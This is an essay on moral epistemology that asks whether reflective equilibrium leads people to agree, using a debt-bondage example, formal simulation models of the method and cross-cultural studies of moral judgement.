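Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, raises the problem for rules of inference rather than moral norms. He supposes people learn some ways of reasoning from their culture, as they learn a language. Most of us think one language is about as good as another, but few think this about ways of reasoning, so we need to know what makes one way of reasoning better than another.

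On one reading of Goodman, for a rule of inference to be justified *just is* for it to be in reflective equilibrium. Stich replies that bad rules can pass this test. Many gamblers think that a number becomes more likely the longer it fails to come up, and some probably still accept this rule after seeing it stated and thinking it over. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorsed versions of it, and an earlier holder of Goodman's professorship wrote one of them. Few people would say that the rule is therefore justified for those who accept it.

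Stich doubts that a wide equilibrium would solve the problem. Someone could bring an absurd rule into line with their philosophical beliefs, especially if those are absurd too. Counting only the equilibrium of experts would not help either, because experts could all be wrong unless we define them as people whose inferences are justified.

His more general argument does not depend on reflective equilibrium. Suppose philosophers worked out exactly what we mean by "justified". We probably learned that concept from our culture too. Another society might reason differently and have a different concept of good reasoning, and its practices might fit that concept as well as ours fit ours. Nobody could decide which way to reason just by knowing that each society's practices fit its own concept.

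The creditors could use the same argument about morality. Perhaps people in their society call a moral view well supported when it agrees with what their ancestors taught. The code meets this standard, and the potter's new view meets hers. If she says her standard is better, they can ask what standard she used to judge that.

Stich leaves open that something could settle such a dispute. Some followers of Wittgenstein say that justification has to end somewhere, and that it makes no sense to ask whether we should reason in ways we call justified. Stich agrees that justification ends somewhere, but he thinks it can go further than this, since people can also judge a way of reasoning by whether it makes them happy, gives them true beliefs or helps them predict and control nature. The gambler's rule does badly by the last of these standards and will lose him money.

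These values are less decisive about bondage, because the two sides disagree partly about whose happiness counts. But they may still help the visitor. If the creditors also trust their ancestors about the weather, and those beliefs keep turning out false, the creditors have some reason to trust their ancestors less about debtors.

### Scanlon on where two people part

Scanlon denies that the existence of two equilibria leads to relativism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we can accept that somebody is well informed and has searched for equilibrium conscientiously without accepting that they are justified in believing the result, let alone that their principles are justified. So the potter can admit that the miller has reflected as carefully as she has and still think his view unjustified.

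She needs a reason to think so, and Scanlon suggests looking for the points where their reflections diverged. They may have started with different considered judgements, or one of them may have changed a judgement that the other kept, or considered a principle that the other never thought of. At each point she should ask whether she still thinks her own decision was better.

The potter and the miller disagree about the ferryman, so she asks the miller what he has in mind. He may be imagining a man who risks his life in a flood, while she was imagining one who could reach out an arm from a safe boat. In that case they might agree about both ferrymen. Or he may fear that nobody would rescue strangers if people could refuse to pay afterwards, and whether that is true is partly a question of fact. She may also realise that thinking of a cousin who drowned has made her surer than she should have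 been.

Suppose people with different starting points reach different norms and find no mistake on either side. Scanlon thinks the right conclusion is then pluralism rather than relativism. Saying that two views are equally justified means comparing them by one standard, which is no less objective than saying that one is better. A relativist would instead say that each view is justified only by the standards of those who hold it.

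The distinction is sound, but it may not satisfy the visitor. Two detectives with the same evidence can reasonably suspect different people, and at most one of them is right. Likewise, the visitor could say that the miller's view is as well justified as the potter's but false. But someone who thought the case for bondage was as good as the case against it would find it hard to explain why she still rejected it, or why the lender should release the farmer because of her opinion.

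### Rawls's search for overlap

In his later work Rawls asked for less than complete agreement. He thought citizens of a free society would always hold different religious and philosophical doctrines, but might all support the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. When everyone accepts the same political conception in wide reflective equilibrium, Rawls called the result *full* reflective equilibrium.

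In the bondage society, the potter thinks that no lender should hold a farmer whose crops have failed. Followers of the religion that frees debtors in the seventh year think that a lender may hold him until then. They disagree about why bondage is wrong and when it becomes wrong, but they agree that nobody should hold a debtor for nine years, and both would free a farmer who has already worked for seven.

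Overlap is also limited in this example, because the consensus covers only what everyone in it accepts. A new debtor still faces years of forced labour, and the miller has not joined the consensus at all. Rawls hoped for a consensus on liberal principles among people who already lived in a democracy and thought of one another as free and equal. He claimed objectivity only for limited political purposes, so the visitor cannot learn from his answer whether the miller is mistaken.

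Other philosophers have brought more people into the process. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, for example, interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. A potter who did this would talk to the farmer before settling on a view. The conversation might bring their equilibria closer together, but the method doesn't guarantee it.

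### Street's acceptance of the result

The American philosopher Sharon Street accepts that the norms people reach through reflection depend on the values they start with. In papers beginning in the 2000s, she argued that a judgement about someone's reasons is true if it follows from that person's own values and the non-moral facts. People can therefore be badly wrong about their reasons, as the potter was when she did not know about the harvests. But Street rejects Korsgaard's claim that everyone who values anything must value humanity.

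Street tests her view on an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. His values are consistent and he has all the facts. Street accepts that he has most reason to torture people, and that he makes no mistake in ignoring the excellent reasons the rest of us have to stop him. Many philosophers think this is reason enough to reject her theory. She replies that he seems so strange because real people are not like him, and that we should not expect our intuitions about someone so alien to be reliable.

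Street attributes the wide agreement among most people to similar starting points, since natural selection favoured creatures that valued their own survival and cared for their children. If there were moral truths independent of what anyone values, she argues, it would be a remarkable coincidence for selection to have led us to them. On her view, if the miller's values support bondage once he knows all the facts, he has reason to support it, and the visitor has reason to oppose him.

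### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers argued about convergence for decades without a version of the method precise enough to test. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, describe one that a computer can run. They represent a topic by a fixed list of sentences, along with the negation of each, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. A person has *commitments*, which are the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, which is a consistent set of sentences that serve as her principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three qualities:

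- **Account** is higher when the commitments match what the theory implies.
- **Systematicity** is higher when the theory has few principles and many consequences.
- **Faithfulness** is lower when the person has dropped or denied more of her initial commitments.

Each score is 1 − *x*², where *x* measures how far she falls short, so a small failure costs little and a large one costs much more. The total score in their examples is

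*Z* = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The simulated person chooses the theory that gives the highest *Z* with her current commitments, then the commitments that give the highest *Z* with that theory. She repeats both steps until nothing changes. The process always ends, because every change raises *Z* and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. She is in full equilibrium if no other combination has a higher *Z* and her theory implies all her commitments and nothing else.

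Beisbart and colleagues try the model on seven abstract sentences whose logical pattern fits the potter's problem well. Two of the sentences can stand for the principles "People must bear the costs they agreed to bear, and no others" and "Nobody should suffer for bad luck". The other five can stand for judgements about cases, and the table shows what each principle implies about them.

| Judgement | Agreed costs | Bad luck |
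|---|---|---|
| A merchant who misjudged the market must repay his loan in full. | True | Not settled |
| A lender may hold a farmer whose crops failed. | True | False |
| The town should help a family whose house is flooded. | True | True |
| The ferryman may not keep the house. | False | True |
| The town should support a wounded soldier. | Not settled | True |

(The agreement principle does not settle the soldier's case because it is unclear what soldiers agree to. The luck principle does not settle the merchant's because it is unclear whether he was unlucky or foolish.)

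Suppose the potter starts by accepting all five judgements. If she adopts the agreement principle and exactly what it implies, she must let the ferryman keep the house and must drop her view about the soldier. If she does the same with the luck principle, she must free the farmer and drop her view about the merchant. In each case she loses two initial commitments on a list of seven sentences, so her faithfulness is 1 − (2/7)², or about 0.918. Her other two scores are both 1, so her total is about 0.992. No other combination does better. She therefore has two equally good equilibria, one that keeps the farmer in bondage and one that frees him, and in the model only chance determines which she reaches.

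The miller starts with the potter's judgements, except that he thinks the ferryman may keep the house. If he accepts exactly what the agreement principle implies, he scores 0.998, and if he accepts exactly what the luck principle implies, he scores 0.982. He ends up approving of bondage. A visitor who differs from the potter only about the farmer has the two scores reversed and ends up rejecting bondage. So two people who agree about three of the five cases at the start can end up disagreeing about bondage.

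The result also depends on the weights. The potter could adopt the luck principle and add her judgement about the merchant as a second principle. This would keep one of her initial commitments but make her theory less simple, and she would score only 0.987. The two principles would score higher than the luck principle alone if faithfulness had more than a third as much weight as systematicity. As Beisbart and colleagues point out, earlier disputes about whether the method is too conservative were premature, since nobody had said how much weight people should give to their initial views.

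The real potter changed her principle to cover only what people *freely* agreed to, which let her free the farmer without excusing the merchant. The simulated potter can make this change only if the revised principle is on the model's list of sentences from the beginning.

### What the simulations found

Freivogel, in *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, used the model to test the complaint that reflective equilibrium mostly tidies up what people already believe. He ran 11,250 set-ups and compared the results with two deliberately unambitious procedures. One finds the fewest principles that yield a person's initial commitments and then accepts whatever follows from those principles. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. He measured how far each procedure moved from the starting point, whether inconsistencies survived, and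 how simple the resulting theory was. The model clearly did better than the two procedures with some weights but could do worse with others. It generally did well when account and systematicity had high weights. This answers the complaint only for people who value systematic theories enough to give up some of their convictions.

Other simulations with the same model tested whether different starting positions lead to the same equilibrium. The computer generated 13,000 random sets of arguments, each connecting seven sentences, and tried two random starting positions with each. Of the 26,000 starting positions, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these led to only one. In 2,444 cases, both starting positions each led to only one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these cases, about 27 per cent, it was the same one.

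In a looser sense, two people agree if their views are compatible, meaning that they can be combined without contradiction. Among pairs that reached full equilibrium, 7 per cent had compatible views before reflection and 31 per cent had them afterwards. But 17 per cent of the pairs that began with compatible views ended with incompatible ones.

A further test tried all 2,186 possible starting positions for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, about 870 of these positions led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different equilibria. So the method does not justify just any combination of views. Yet in all 30 sets, every sentence was contained in some equilibrium and its negation in another. For a sentence about bondage, this would mean that some starting point leads to approval and another to condemnation.

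Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, got a less encouraging result with a different model. Ten simulated people each consider cases one at a time. A case has five features, each present or absent, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition about a case conflicts with the principle, the person may ignore the intuition, postpone the case, choose a new central case, or change the limit. The rules guarantee that each person reaches their own equilibrium.

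When the ten people started with different principles, they reached almost ten different equilibria. Even those who started with the same principle often diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each conflict was another chance to revise their principles differently. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they had a lot in common, including their first principle, their habits for resolving conflicts, the features they considered most important, and the order in which they met the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter conclude that agreement may show that people have had similar histories of reflection, rather than that they have discovered something about the subject.

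The two models differ partly because they represent different ways of reflecting. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, people can survey all the sentences at once and they value simple theories, which reduces the number of positions they can reach. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, people can't reopen a case they have decided. Baumgaertner and Lassiter meant this and similar simplifications to make equilibrium easier to reach. The restriction does make it easier for each person, but it may also preserve accidental differences that real people would later correct. Neither set of simulations includes people talking to one another, as real people do.

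Such models can show what follows from a precisely stated version of the method. They refute the claim that it allows any set of beliefs, and they make it hard to maintain that careful reflection alone must lead everyone to agree. They cannot show how often people would agree, because random sentences have no moral content and random starting points leave out everything people have in common. For that we need to know how much people's moral views differ.

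### How far moral codes differ

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry thinks moralities are collections of solutions to problems of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), he and his coauthors Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's possessions. They searched anthropologists' descriptions of ethics in 60 societies, from more than 600 sources, and recorded whether people there regarded such behaviour as good or bad.

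They found 962 relevant judgements, and in 961 of them people considered the cooperative behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where an anthropologist had reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of others. The researchers found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region of the world, but they did not find all seven in every society.

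Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the study to 256 societies in *Moral Universals* (2024). Reading so much material by hand would have taken years, so they listed words associated with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in descriptions of another 196 societies. They again found most of the values in most societies, with small differences by region and by how people made a living. The computer's results matched the earlier hand coding reasonably well.

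These studies are good evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, but they provide much less evidence about bondage. The researchers looked for seven values they had chosen in advance, so they could easily have missed values unrelated to cooperation. They relied on what anthropologists chose to record, which was often what people said rather than what they did. Both studies also used the same archive, so the second is only partly independent of the first. Counting words is a crude way to find out what people think, since a word can appear in a description of a rule that nobody follows.

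Two societies can share all seven values on Curry's list and still disagree about which matter more and whom they protect. The creditors respect possessions, keep their bargains and help their neighbours after a flood. They could follow all seven values and still hold the farmer for nine years.

H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared how people judge particular acts in ten societies, eight of them small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers. They told 322 people short stories in which somebody stole, hit another person, poisoned a water supply or broke a food taboo, either on purpose or by accident. People in Los Angeles judged intentional acts much more harshly than accidents, while on the Fijian island of Yasawa intentions made very little difference. Every society took some account of intentions or excuses, but they varied in how much these counted and for which offences.

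This matters for the farmer because a society that cares little about intentions may see little difference between a debtor who cannot pay and one who will not. But the samples were small, averaging about 32 people per society, and people in different places may understand the same story differently. For example, people told that someone took another person's bag by mistake may doubt that it was a mistake.

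Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) investigated the difference further in two studies. Yasawans consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, and in the first study they judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. In the second, the researchers had some of them think about people's thoughts before judging, and these participants judged the failed attempts more harshly. At least some of the difference therefore seems to depend on what people pay attention to, and reflection might reduce it. But the experiment does not show which judgement is correct, and the researchers might as easily have described the North Americans as paying too little attention to harm.

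Large surveys often find both agreement and difference. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about runaway trolleys. In every country, more people accepted diverting the trolley towards one person than pushing someone in front of it. But the proportion who accepted pushing varied considerably between countries.

All these studies describe the judgements people make now, which may differ from those they would make after long reflection. Two societies that disagree only because one has false beliefs about harvests may agree once both know the facts, while reflection may divide societies that agree only because neither has thought about a hard case.

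### What agreement or disagreement would show

Even if everyone who reflected carefully came to reject bondage, this would not prove objectivism, since relativism is compatible with universal agreement. The agreement might also have a cause unrelated to moral truth. In the simulations, people moved closer to agreement even though their sentences were about nothing, and a shared preference for simple theories was enough to bring some of them together. For human beings, Street would add another possible cause, the preferences that evolution has given nearly all of us.

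Lasting disagreement would not prove relativism, since one side may be mistaken or may lack the experience needed to see what is wrong with its view. But if an objectivist explains every disagreement this way without identifying the mistake, no amount of disagreement could count against objectivism.

Evidence can still make one view more probable without proving it. How far it does so depends on how much more likely the evidence would be if that view were true. Suppose someone thinks objectivism and relativism equally probable, and would expect agreement about bondage with a probability of 0.6 if objectivism were true. If human nature makes agreement almost as likely under relativism, say 0.5, then finding agreement raises the probability of objectivism only from 50 to about 55 per cent. If agreement would be surprising under relativism, say 0.2, it raises the probability to 75 per cent.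 (These figures are invented, and philosophers would dispute any real ones.)

Agreement would therefore be the strongest evidence for objectivism when shared instincts and shared history do not explain it. Objectivists would have such evidence if people from societies that had developed separately, with opposite views about debt bondage, all came to reject it after learning the same facts and hearing the same arguments. The evidence would be stronger if these people included creditors who stood to lose if the practice ended.

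The history of abolition is less clear evidence. A 1956 United Nations convention requires the states that join it to abolish debt bondage, and most states have joined. But these states had been trading, arguing and fighting with one another for centuries, and some gave up slavery under pressure from stronger powers. To judge how strong this agreement is as evidence, we would have to know how much of it came from persuasion.

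The strongest evidence for relativism would be a disagreement that survived the kind of inquiry Scanlon recommends. The two sides would have to accept the same facts, imagine the same case, have nothing at stake, and understand each other's reasons. If they still disagreed about whether a lender may hold the farmer, and neither could find where the other had gone wrong, it would be harder to believe that one of them was missing a truth. One such case might be a curiosity, but an objectivist would struggle to explain many of them on matters as serious as a person's liberty.

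People may also agree on some moral questions but not others. Curry's results make it plausible that people everywhere would still value returning favours after careful reflection. Nobody has yet run a comparable study of what people from different societies think about debt and liberty after they have had time to reflect, the relevant facts and a chance to argue with one another.
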